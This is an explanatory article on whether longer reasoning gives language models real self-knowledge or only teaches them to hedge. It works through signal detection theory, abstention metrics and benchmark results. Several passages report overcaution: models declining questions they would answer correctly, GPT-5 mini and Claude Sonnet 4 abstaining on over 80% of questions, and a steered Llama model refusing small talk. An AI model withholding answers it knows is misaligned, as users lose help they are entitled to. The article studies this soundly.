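# Does extra test-time reasoning give language models self-knowledge, or teach them to hedge?

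## The two explanations and the behaviour they are meant to explain

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before its final answer. Some reasoning models reply "I don't know" more often than models that answer immediately. One explanation, self-knowledge, is that reasoning helps the model tell the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong. The other, learned hedging, is that training has taught the model to express caution whether or not it has the right answer.

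Either explanation also has to allow for models that decline fewer questions when they reason longer. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* and found that longer reasoning made some, such as Grok-3 mini, decline more questions, and others, such as gpt-oss-20b, decline fewer.

### Reasoning models and the length of their reasoning

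A reasoning trace is the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer. Users often never see it. OpenAI bills for this text but does not show it, and one response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, according to its developer guide. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to the computation used to train it. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides it into parallel compute, such as drawing many independent answers and taking a majority vote, and sequential compute, in which later steps build on earlier ones. A long reasoning trace is sequential, and researchers usually measure it in tokens.

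Models learn the habit of reasoning in training. Developers often use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to problems whose answers can be checked. They can also train a model to imitate examples of reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues trained an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, for 26 minutes on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces written by one of Google's Gemini models. Their grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions correct, but they kept the others because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning more than the results. A model can therefore learn a way of reasoning from examples that are partly wrong, and phrases of doubt are as much a part of it as the useful steps.

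Zhao and colleagues sort the ways of lengthening or shortening a trace into three kinds. With an effort setting, the developer sends a named level along with the question. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", though not every model supports all of them. *Steering thinking*, a page of Anthropic's documentation, describes effort as soft guidance. It says that Claude determines for each request whether to reason at all, and that no level guarantees it will. Outsiders cannot easily tell what else an effort setting changes, a problem that *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) raises about OpenAI's o1. A higher level could make a model more willing to commit to an answer as well as lengthen its trace, and an experiment that varies only the level would not separate the two effects.

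A token budget is the number of reasoning tokens a model should aim to use. Zhao and colleagues gave the Gemini 2.5 models budgets from 256 to 2,048 tokens and found that the low budgets often left the reasoning unfinished. An "I don't know" at a low budget may therefore mean only that the model had not finished reasoning.

Budget forcing, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced, changes the reasoning trace directly. To shorten the reasoning, the researcher inserts the marker that ends it, and the model has to give its best answer so far. To lengthen it, the researcher blocks that marker when the model tries to stop and adds the word "Wait". In one example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets two and tries to finish. After the added "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets three. On 30 problems from a secondary-school mathematics competition, budget forcing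 raised accuracy from 50% to 57%. Accuracy levelled off after six extensions, and blocking the marker too often can send the model into loops.

Budget forcing gives the tightest control over length, but it extends reasoning by inserting "Wait", a word people write when they doubt what they have just written. If a model abstains more often after several insertions, the cause could be the extra computation or the suggestion of doubt.

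### What counts as abstaining

Abstention is declining to give a definite answer, such as by replying "I don't know" or pointing out that information is missing. The line between abstaining and answering is not always clear. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) survey research on abstention in *Know Your Limits* and describe a spectrum that includes partial abstention, where a model declines and then guesses. Kirichenko and colleagues count caveats and answers to only part of a question as abstention. Zhao and colleagues have a grader label every response "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", which leaves no separate category for a hedged guess. Two studies can therefore report different abstention rates for similar behaviour.

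A program outside the model can also make it abstain. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) stop a model mid-reasoning when its estimated chance of success falls below a set value. Such a program can use signs of failure that the model would ignore, so the program's success does not prove that the model would have abstained on its own.

A model may have reason to abstain in two kinds of cases. In the first, the question has an answer but the model lacks the knowledge or skill to give it. For example, few people, and perhaps few models, could name the US television station on which the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* first appeared. In the second, the question has no answer as posed. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of an owner whose dog is prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give without stating the dog's weight.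 The second kind also includes questions that rest on a false premise or that nobody can yet answer.

The two occasions call for different abilities. A model needs some information about itself, or at least about what models like it tend to know, to decline the television question at the right time. To decline the dosage question, it only needs to notice that a number is missing, which a careful reader with no self-knowledge could do. Good abstention on unanswerable questions is therefore weaker evidence of self-knowledge than good abstention on hard ones. Wen and colleagues add human values as another reason to decline, for example when a request is dangerous. These refusals are irrelevant to both explanations because the model may know the answer.

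### The two explanations

According to the self-knowledge explanation, reasoning lets the model test possible answers before it gives one. The model generates candidate answers and checks them against whatever else it can recall. It may find that they conflict, that nothing supports them, or that two methods of calculation give different results. These checks can't supply a fact the model never learned, but they can show how well it learned the facts it has. The model then abstains when its candidate answers fail the checks.

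The idea is older than reasoning models. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that language models could judge with some success whether their own answers were true, and did better after seeing several of their other attempts. The researchers also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they knew it, and this ability only partly carried over to other kinds of task.

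On the learned-hedging explanation, the doubt in the trace is a habit of style. The model learned it from training that included many traces with second thoughts or rewarded cautious endings. A longer trace has room for more second thoughts, which make the final answer more cautious. The model then abstains more often, but it withholds right answers as readily as wrong ones. Training can have this kind of effect. Wen and colleagues cite two studies in which further training on examples of abstention led models to decline more questions that they should have answered. Instructions can also change how willing a model is to answer. Zhao and colleagues asked most of their models to answer only when sure, but dropped the request for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which abstained on more than 80% of questions when given it.

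Suppose that a user asks a reasoning model when the footbridge in a small town opened. The model writes the following (invented) trace and then answers "I don't know":

> I think the Tarnwick footbridge opened in 1887. Or was that the railway station? Wait, let me check. An iron bridge would fit the 1880s, but that doesn't give me a year. I'm not certain of 1887, so I should say I don't know.

If the self-knowledge explanation is right, the mix-up with the railway station is a sign of a weak memory. With a firm memory of the date, the model would not have considered another one, and the trace would have ended with 1887 as the answer. If the learned-hedging explanation is right, "Wait, let me check" and the doubt at the end are stock phrases that the model would also have written about a bridge whose date it had right. 1887 may even be correct. This trace alone can't show which explanation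 is right. That would require looking at many other questions, including those where the model's first guess was right, to see whether it expresses doubt on those too.

Both explanations concern what the extra reasoning adds. A model might already have had a fair idea of its limits before reasoning, and gained only caution from it. It might also have gained some self-knowledge and some caution. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, point out that a model that hedges every answer equally gives its user no signal, however modest it sounds.

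Both explanations can be adapted to cases where reasoning makes a model abstain less. If reasoning gives the model self-knowledge, it may answer more often because it recognises that it has worked out the answer. Alternatively, training may have taught it to give definite answers instead of hedging. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the latter for the models they tested, since rewards for correct answers may favour definite and confident ones.

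### Three strengths of self-knowledge

Researchers mean different things when they write that a model "knows what it knows", and people often treat evidence for a weaker claim as evidence for a stronger one.

In the weak sense, a model has self-knowledge to the extent that the questions it declines are ones it would get wrong. This concerns only behaviour, and a researcher can check it by making the model answer the questions it declined. Self-knowledge in this sense is all that matters to a user who wants fewer wrong answers. It is also fairly easy to achieve, because a model that had learned to decline questions about minor politicians would mostly decline questions it would have got wrong, without assessing its own answers.

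In the middle sense, the model must have an internal signal of whether its answer is correct, and that signal must drive the abstention. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, use a similar division from psychology, between monitoring one's own thinking and controlling it. A model can have the signal and fail to act on it. According to *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), reasoning models routinely identify in the trace that a question lacks a premise, then invent a default assumption and answer with confidence. Abstention can also be driven by something other than a signal of correctness. The experiments in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) come close to showing this. They artificially strengthened a pattern in the models' internal activity that goes with abstaining. Abstention rose to between 88% and 98% on questions that were subjective,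 ambiguous or had answers that soon go out of date, but it also rose from 8–14% to 64–90% on small talk, where there was nothing to abstain from. Greeted with "Hey man, what's up?", a Llama model replied that there was no earlier conversation to go on. This looks more like a general tendency to withhold answers than a judgement about any particular answer.

In the strong sense of self-knowledge, the model has information about itself that an outsider lacks, which philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can recognise without watching their own behaviour. Kadavath and colleagues noted early on that a model trained to predict its own success might be learning how hard a question is in general, which another model could also learn. The natural test is to compare the model's predictions about itself with an outsider's.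 In *Looking Inward* (2024), researchers trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first from records of that behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate.

Apparent self-knowledge can fail such a test. Some models seem able to report their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their choice of words is. But in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models judged their own temperature no better than other models did, which suggests that they were inferring it from the style of the text. Reasoning traces offer outsiders a similar cue. Davidov and colleagues note that traces ending in a wrong answer tend to be longer than those ending in a right one, and anyone who can see a trace can count its tokens.

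The strong sense is the hardest to establish, but it does not imply the other two. A model could have privileged information and never use it to abstain, or it could abstain very well using cues available to everyone.

### Where confidence can be read

A model either answers or abstains, and much of the research looks for a graded measure of confidence behind that choice. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) distinguishes three sources of such a measure that don't require training anything on the model's internal states.

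At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of the tokens in its answer can serve as its confidence. Not every company lets outside users see these token probabilities. They can also be misleading for reasoning models, because once the reasoning trace has reached 1887 as the answer, "1887" becomes a very likely next token, whether or not the date is right.

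Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, typically on a scale from 0 to 100. It is available for any model, but the habits of style that shape the rest of the answer can affect it too. The boundary between stated confidence and token probabilities is not sharp. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that takes the probabilities of the ten digits a model could write next in its confidence score and averages over them.

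Measuring agreement between repeated samples means asking a model the same question several times, with some randomness in the wording, and counting how often it gives the same answer. Yona and colleagues think a model's stated confidence should track this agreement, so a model that claims to be sure should be likely to give the same answer again. Agreement can be misleading, though, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

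The three measures can differ. For example, a model with a strong habit of hedging might state 60% confidence in a correct answer that it gives ten times out of ten.

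## How the two explanations differ in measurable terms

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Suppose a radar operator stays silent while an aircraft approaches. He may be unable to tell its echo from noise, or he may have noticed the echo but wanted more evidence before raising the alarm. The theory has a separate measure for each possibility, and the same two measures can help distinguish self-knowledge from learned hedging.

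If a model has some level of confidence in every answer it could give, that confidence can be plotted as two overlapping bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. If the model has any self-knowledge, the curve for right answers is centered at a higher level of confidence. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is called d' (pronounced "d-prime"). It measures discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The model abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold that psychologists call the criterion, which measures willingness to answer.

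Learned hedging raises the threshold without changing d', whereas self-knowledge gained through reasoning increases d'. A habit of sounding less sure also counts as a threshold shift, because lowering the confidence in every answer by one unit has the same effect on abstention as raising the threshold by one unit.

### A worked example

Take 1,000 questions, and suppose that a model would get exactly half of them right if it had to answer them all. Its confidence in wrong answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its confidence in right answers follows one with mean d' and the same standard deviation. Three settings give these results:

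| d' | Threshold | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Questions declined | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 421 | 250 | 329 | 63% |
| 1 | 1 | 250 | 79 | 671 | 76% |
| 2 | 1 | 421 | 79 | 500 | 84% |

With d' at 1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 removes more than two-thirds of the wrong answers, leaving 79. A user who notices only the errors would think the model far more reliable. But the model now also withholds 171 right answers, the same as the number of wrong answers it stopped giving. With d' at 2 and the threshold still at 1, the model also gives 79 wrong answers, but it keeps 421 right ones. A researcher can tell these two models apart only by also counting the right answers each one withheld.

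Plotting accuracy on the answered questions against the share of questions declined, for every possible threshold, gives a curve for each model. Both models have 50% accuracy when they decline nothing. With d' at 1, accuracy rises to 63% when the model declines a third of the questions, 69% at half and 76% at two-thirds. With d' at 2, it rises to 71%, 84% and 93% at the same points. A threshold shift moves a model along its curve, while better discrimination lifts the whole curve. A fair comparison of a model with and without reasoning therefore holds the share of answered questions fixed, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, call comparing at matched coverage.

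A model's accuracy does not always rise when its less confident answers are excluded. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 models the same 524 questions and asked them whether to keep or withdraw each answer and whether to bet on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 92.7% right overall and 98.7% right on the 30% of answers it was most confident about. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy stayed flat. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, accuracy fell from 85.3% overall to 11.3% on its most confident tenth, and 98.6% of the answers it withdrew were right. R1's choices therefore tracked which answers were right, but in reverse, possibly because it misread the options.

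### Comparison with random abstention

A model that declined questions by tossing a coin would have a flat curve, at 50% in the worked example. As Zhang and colleagues point out, declining at random lowers the number of wrong answers without improving any single decision. A model that is said to know when to abstain should therefore at least do better than random abstention. If it is made to answer the questions it declined and is right as often as on those it chose to answer, its abstentions were no better than random.

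A model can beat random abstention even if reasoning added no self-knowledge. In the worked example, the model with d' at 1 and a threshold of 0 gives 671 answers. Withholding 341 of them at random would remove 214 right answers and 127 wrong ones. Raising the threshold to 1 withholds the same number but removes 171 right answers and 171 wrong ones. The model does better than chance because it already had some discrimination, and the stricter threshold makes more use of it. We can conclude that reasoning improved discrimination only if the model beats its own curve from before the reasoning.

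Learned hedging can be mild or strong. In the mild form, the model applies a stricter threshold to the confidence it already had, so it stays on its old curve. In the strong form, stock phrases of doubt lead it to abstain regardless of its confidence, so it drops below its old curve towards the flat line. Learned hedging would therefore be consistent with either unchanged or lower discrimination after reasoning.

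### Estimating d' and the threshold from counts

Researchers rarely see a model's confidence directly, but they can estimate both quantities from counts. Let H be the share of questions the model answers among those it would get right, and F the share it answers among those it would get wrong. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, and c is the threshold measured from the midpoint between the two peaks. In the first row of the table H is 0.84 and F is 0.50, which gives a d' of 1 and a c of −0.5. In the second row d' is still 1 and c has risen to +0.5.

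Such threshold shifts occur in real models. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, abstain when they should. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, d' barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.32, while the criterion moved from 0.49 to 0.76, which on that test's scale means a stronger lean towards acting. The newer model abstained less but was hardly better at distinguishing tasks it should carry out from tasks it should not.

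Training can also produce such a shift on its own. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked models whether using a certain tool would help in a given situation. They found a pattern in the models' internal activity that made them more willing to say yes, strengthened it artificially, and then trained four models to imitate their own altered copies. This training moved the threshold, with no significant change in sensitivity. The models became more willing to say yes, whereas learned hedging would make them more cautious. Most of the models in the study also had reasoning switched off. Still, the experiment shows that training can change willingness to act with little change in sensitivity.

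Asking a model to be careful can affect more than its caution. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) told GPT-5 and two other models that one of two possible answers carried a high risk. In most cases the models became more reluctant to give that answer, but d' sometimes changed as well, by 41% in one of GPT-5's tasks. A study that varies the wording of its instructions therefore needs to measure both caution and d'.

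The formulas for d' and c assume that the two bell curves have the same width. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) tested this assumption on four small models without special reasoning training and found that confidence varied more for right answers than for wrong ones in some models, and less in others. When the widths differ, shifting the threshold alone can change the estimated d', so a small change in d' is weak evidence of better discrimination.

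### What the common metrics measure

Coverage is the share of questions a model answers. Selective accuracy is its accuracy on those questions, and selective risk is the share of them it gets wrong. A threshold shift changes all three, and they need to be reported together. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that selective risk is undefined for a model that always abstains, because there are no answers to count.

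The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, summarizes the trade-off in one number. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) computes it by sorting the answers from most to least confident, finding the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on through the full set, and averaging these rates. Lower is better. In the worked example, the AURC is about 0.30 when d' is 1 and 0.20 when d' is 2, compared with 0.50 for random abstention. Even a perfect ranking, with every right answer above every wrong one, would score about 0.15, because half the answers are wrong and the full ranking includes them. For this reason, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports only the excess over a perfect ranking. A threshold shift leaves AURC unchanged, but a model can lower it by getting more answers right, without getting better at distinguishing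 right answers from wrong ones.

AUROC is the probability that a random right answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one. It is 0.5 for a model that can't tell them apart and 1 for a model that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. In the worked example, it is 0.76 when d' is 1 and 0.92 when d' is 2, whatever the threshold. Because it changes with d' but not with the threshold, AUROC is the most useful single metric for separating the two explanations. However, a model can get a high AUROC over many questions just by recognising which ones are hard. Comparing repeated answers to the same question removes that cue.

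AUROC is independent of the threshold only if the researcher has a graded measure of confidence for every question, including those the model declined. If the researcher knows only whether the model answered, AUROC changes with the threshold. With d' at 1, it is 0.67 at a threshold of 1 and 0.57 at a threshold of 2, though the model's discrimination is the same. Something similar may have happened in Cacioli's study of 20 models. The reasoning version of Qwen 80B had an AUROC of 0.518, against 0.584 for the ordinary version, but it withdrew only five of its 524 answers, which left little variation in confidence to rank. Cacioli recognises that such models reach a measurement ceiling. The lower score is therefore poor evidence that the reasoning version has less self-knowledge.

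Expected calibration error, or ECE, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A model can have a perfect ECE even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli imagines a model A that states 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time. Model B states 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, and is right 80% of the time. A's ECE is zero and B's is 0.16, so A looks better, even though only B's confidence shows which answers are wrong.

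The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and A scores 0.09 while B scores 0.074. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so an improvement could come from either.

ECE and the Brier score stay the same if a model becomes less willing to answer without changing its stated confidence, but they change if a cautious manner lowers that confidence. If a model is overconfident throughout and training teaches it to subtract ten points from every confidence figure, both scores improve while AUROC stays the same. Better calibration after reasoning is therefore compatible with learned hedging. If researchers compute any of these metrics only on answered questions, a shift in the model's threshold for answering can also change the result by changing which questions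 are included.

All the metrics depend on correct grading. Cacioli redid an analysis because the automatic grader had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, often when the answer was inside a longer sentence. After the correction, the model whose confidence had seemed most informative fell to third of four. If reasoning makes final answers longer or shorter, the same grading error could look like a change in self-knowledge.

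### How cautious a model should be

A higher threshold is sometimes the right choice. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and abstaining earns nothing. If p is the chance that the model is right, answering earns p − k(1 − p) points on average, which is better than abstaining only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With no penalty, the model should always guess. With a penalty of 1, it should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

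*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) recommends that tests state in their instructions how confident a model must be to answer. For example, a test could instruct the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, and state that the penalty for errors is set to match that threshold. Without a stated threshold, the paper argues, no model can be best for every user unless it is always right.

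In the worked example, with d' at 1 and a penalty of 1, thresholds of 0 and 1 both score 171 points. With a penalty of 3, the threshold of 0 scores −329 and the threshold of 1 scores 12. A user for whom errors do serious harm has good reason to prefer the more cautious threshold of 1, although the model's self-knowledge is the same at both. Learned hedging can therefore be useful, and a higher score on such a test does not rule it out.

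A further test is to vary the stated penalty for wrong answers. A model that abstains based on its confidence should decline more questions as the penalty rises, starting with those it is most likely to get wrong. A model with a fixed habit of hedging would decline about the same questions at every penalty. More abstention at high penalties would not by itself show self-knowledge, because mentioning penalties could make a model more cautious on all questions.

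### How a single number misleads

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), gives models 6,000 questions on 42 topics and instructs them to answer only if confident. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions, so a model that refuses every question gets 0%, the best possible score.

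In a newer version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B was next at 8%. It has only 1.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned, so it probably knows far fewer facts than the largest models. The same low rate could result from recognising the limits of its knowledge or from declining to answer almost every question.

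In the worked example, the hallucination rate is a poor guide to discrimination. With d' at 1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the rate from 43% to 11% without improving discrimination. With d' at 2 and a threshold of 1, the rate is 14%, so the model with better discrimination looks worse, even though it gives 171 more right answers and the same 79 wrong ones. This happens because the denominator excludes right answers, so the 79 errors are divided by a smaller total.

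The benchmark's main score, the Omniscience Index, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and divides by the number of questions, so each error carries a penalty of 1. It rewards both knowledge and caution, but a model that refused every question would get 0. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in their first test. They add that the case is rare in practice, since even the model that refused most often attempted 42% of the questions.

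Even reporting both accuracy and the share of questions answered does not always show which model is better at choosing what to decline. Zhang and colleagues compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second model gives far more correct answers, but also far more wrong ones. It might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

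### The Refusal Index

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Refusal Index, a measure intended to remove the effect of the refusal rate. The index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if the two probabilities are unrelated.

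The researchers run the test twice, because measuring those probabilities directly would mean asking every question many times. In the first run the model may refuse, and in the second it has to answer the questions it refused. The researchers then sort the questions into four groups, according to whether the model refused and whether its answer, forced or not, was wrong. They assume that the model has a tendency to refuse and a tendency to err, each following a bell curve, and that it refuses or errs when the relevant tendency passes a cut-off. They set the two cut-offs from the observed rates of refusal and error, then find the correlation between the tendencies that best fits the four counts. A stricter cut-off for refusing changes the counts but should not change the correlation.

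Pan and colleagues tested this with four sets of instructions that encouraged refusal to different degrees. For a typical model, the index varied by about 9% of its average value across the four sets, while more familiar scores built from the same counts varied by 19% to 47%. The index was less steady for Gemma-3-12B, varying by 23%. It also needs a fairly large set of questions to give a stable result.

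The researchers ran Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode on and off. The instructions told the model to reason through the question in both modes, so it may also have reasoned in its visible reply when thinking was off, and the test does not compare reasoning with no reasoning at all. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the model refused 71% of questions with thinking and 68% without, and the Refusal Index was 0.34 both times. These results suggest that turning thinking on made the model slightly more reluctant to answer but no better at choosing what to refuse.

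The index compares different questions with one another, so a model that had only learned which topics are difficult could also score well. The index therefore measures self-knowledge only in the weak sense.

### When reasoning also changes the answers

The worked example kept the number of right answers fixed at 500, but reasoning often lets a model answer correctly where it would have failed. Fewer errors may then have nothing to do with abstention. Zhang and colleagues separate the two effects with a formula for the error rate r at coverage c:

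r = r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) × D

r₀ is the error rate when the original model answers every question, and A is the net number of answers corrected, as a share of the questions answered. D is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. In the worked example where d' is 2 and half the questions are declined, r₀/c is 1, A is 0 and D is 0.84, which leaves an error rate of 0.16.

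They applied the formula to TruthRL, a training method that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and neither rewards nor penalises abstaining. They compared it with a simple filter, which took the model from before that training and discarded the answers whose meaning varied most between repeated attempts. At matched coverage, D averaged 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for the filter. TruthRL had the lower error rate because it also answered more questions correctly, with A averaging 5%. So training meant to teach abstention gave the model little advantage over the filter in choosing which questions to decline. The benefits of reasoning need to be broken down in the same way.

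Changes in accuracy complicate AUROC as well. Someone who sees a faint image more clearly has more information for judging whether they identified it correctly. Better performance on the task can therefore raise AUROC even if the person is no better at judging themselves. Psychologists address this with a measure called meta-d'. The person first chooses between two options, such as "present" and "absent", and then rates their confidence. Here d' measures how well they tell the two kinds of image apart, whereas in the worked example it measured the separation between right and wrong answers. Meta-d' is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the same confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d' by d' shows how much of the available information the person used in their ratings, and a ratio of 1 means they used all of it.

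Servajean and Servajean used the measure on GPT-5 and two other models. One task was to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, and another was to detect whether someone had deleted a "the". The ratio ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. GPT-5's AUROC followed its performance on the tasks and differed significantly between them, but its ratio did not differ significantly. From AUROC alone, one would have concluded that GPT-5 was better at judging itself on some tasks than on others.

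The method does not work for free-form answers. A question such as "When did this bridge open?" has no two options to tell apart, so there is no task d' to divide by. Researchers can treat "right" and "wrong" as the two options, but then they compute d' and meta-d' from the same table of confidence against correctness, so the ratio is close to 1 however well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli computed the ratio this way in an early version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* and later withdrew those results.

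The replacement measure is the fraction of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that the model's confidence removes. It ranged from 0.15 to 0.30 for the four models tested on a set of trivia questions. Models with higher values gained more accuracy from declining the half of the questions they were less confident about, with gains of 26 percentage points for the model with the highest value and 17 for the one with the lowest. The measure doesn't require a two-option task, but it ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC did. It also doesn't estimate how much the model could have known about its own answers, so it cannot serve the same purpose as the meta-d' ratio. For free-form questions, a safer design is to fix a set of answers and have the model judge them with and without reasoning. Accuracy then stays constant, so any gain in AUROC must come from better judgement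 of the same answers.

### What each explanation predicts

The comparison with outside predictors in this table bears only on the strong sense of self-knowledge.

| Evidence | If reasoning adds self-knowledge | If reasoning adds learned hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and abstention counts | At matched coverage, more of the declined questions are ones the model would get wrong | The model stays on its old abstention-accuracy curve or falls below it |
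| Models that abstain less after reasoning | The questions they newly answer are mostly ones they get right | Training has taught boldness instead: they newly answer questions they get wrong as well, as after a lower threshold |
| Unanswerable questions | Abstention rises on these, with little change on similar questions that have answers | Abstention rises on both |
| Stated confidence | AUROC rises | Stated figures fall across the board; ECE may improve, but AUROC does not |
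| Probes of internal states | A probe predicts correctness better after reasoning, and abstention follows that signal | The signal of correctness is no stronger, and abstention follows a general tendency to withhold answers |
| Outside predictors | In the strong sense only: the model predicts its own success better than an outsider with the same text | The model has no advantage over the outsider |
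| Reasoning traces | Doubt appears mainly where the first guess was wrong | Doubt is about as common where the first guess was right |
| Training experiments | Training on reasoning improves discrimination, including on new topics | Cautious examples or rewards for abstaining change the abstention rate but not discrimination |

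## Experiments that vary thinking on questions with answers

The most direct way to study how reasoning affects abstention is to keep the model and questions the same, vary how long the model reasons, and count its right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. If every question has an answer, each abstention either prevents a wrong answer or withholds a right one.

### Mathematics with a threshold set by the researchers

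Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (*Is That Your Final Answer?*, 2025) gave two reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1-32B and s1-32B, the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition for high-school students. They used budget forcing to vary the reasoning length from 500 to 8,000 tokens in steps of 100, and took an answer at each length. Every answer was a three-digit number, and they measured the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to those digits. They then discarded answers whose confidence fell below a threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95.

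At a threshold of 0, the program kept every answer, and accuracy rose with the reasoning budget. At 0.95, it kept few answers from short reasoning, but those were nearly always right. Longer reasoning produced more right answers above the threshold, though accuracy on the answered problems sometimes fell. R1-32B's average confidence in its right answers also rose, even though these now included problems it had got wrong with shorter reasoning.

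A fall in selective accuracy need not make a model less useful. Suppose a model answers four problems correctly after short reasoning, then answers 16 after long reasoning and gets 13 right. Its selective accuracy drops from 100% to 81%, but if each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, its score rises from 4 to 10. When Jurayj and colleagues scored models this way, the models did far better with a confidence threshold of 0.95 than when they answered everything. R1-32B also scored well above s1-32B at large budgets, although the two scored about equally when they had to answer every problem.

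Jurayj and colleagues conclude that more computation can help models distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, but the evidence for this is mixed. If the number of right answers above the threshold grows while selective accuracy falls, more wrong answers must also have passed the threshold. Greater confidence in right answers improves discrimination only if confidence in wrong answers doesn't rise as much. With only 30 problems, one or two answers could also change the accuracy considerably at a high threshold. And because the researchers set the threshold, the experiment shows only that the token probabilities contain useful information about correctness, not that either model would act on it.

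### Longer reasoning on factual questions

Zhao and colleagues let the models decide when to abstain and gave them no access to a search engine. They took 800 questions from SimpleQA, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010, and 600 from FACTS Parametric, which reflects what users commonly ask. They also used the 824 questions in FRAMES, which require combining several facts, for example to find the Pink Floyd album released in the year Picasso died.

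Longer reasoning had little effect on accuracy in most of the 14 models. For example, o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy almost didn't change. The share of wrong answers changed more. On SimpleQA, it rose by 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, 12 for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5, but fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

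Zhao and colleagues then examined the questions on which a model gave a wrong answer at one reasoning length but not at the other. Of the SimpleQA questions that Grok-3 mini got wrong at low effort but not at high effort, it declined 93.1% at high effort and answered the rest correctly. For gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% of the new wrong answers at high effort were to questions it had declined at low effort. The researchers conclude that most of these changes occurred because the models became more or less willing to answer.

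This may look like evidence for learned hedging in Grok-3 mini, but the 93.1% covers only questions that the model had first got wrong. One also needs to know how many right answers turned into abstentions. Zhao and colleagues do not give that number, but their F-score puts a limit on the net loss of right answers:

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

Here c, i and n are the shares of questions the model got right, got wrong and declined. They add up to 1, so F is also 2c / (1 + c + i). Zhao and colleagues report that Grok-3 mini's F-score stayed the same. If it was exactly the same while i fell by 0.044, the model gave about 35 fewer wrong answers on the 800 questions and lost at most 4.4% of its right ones.

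Random abstention would have lowered the F-score, so Grok-3 mini's extra abstentions were better than random on balance. A slightly stricter threshold for answering could have had the same effect, even if the model got no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The model may also have withheld some right answers and made up for them by recalling others.

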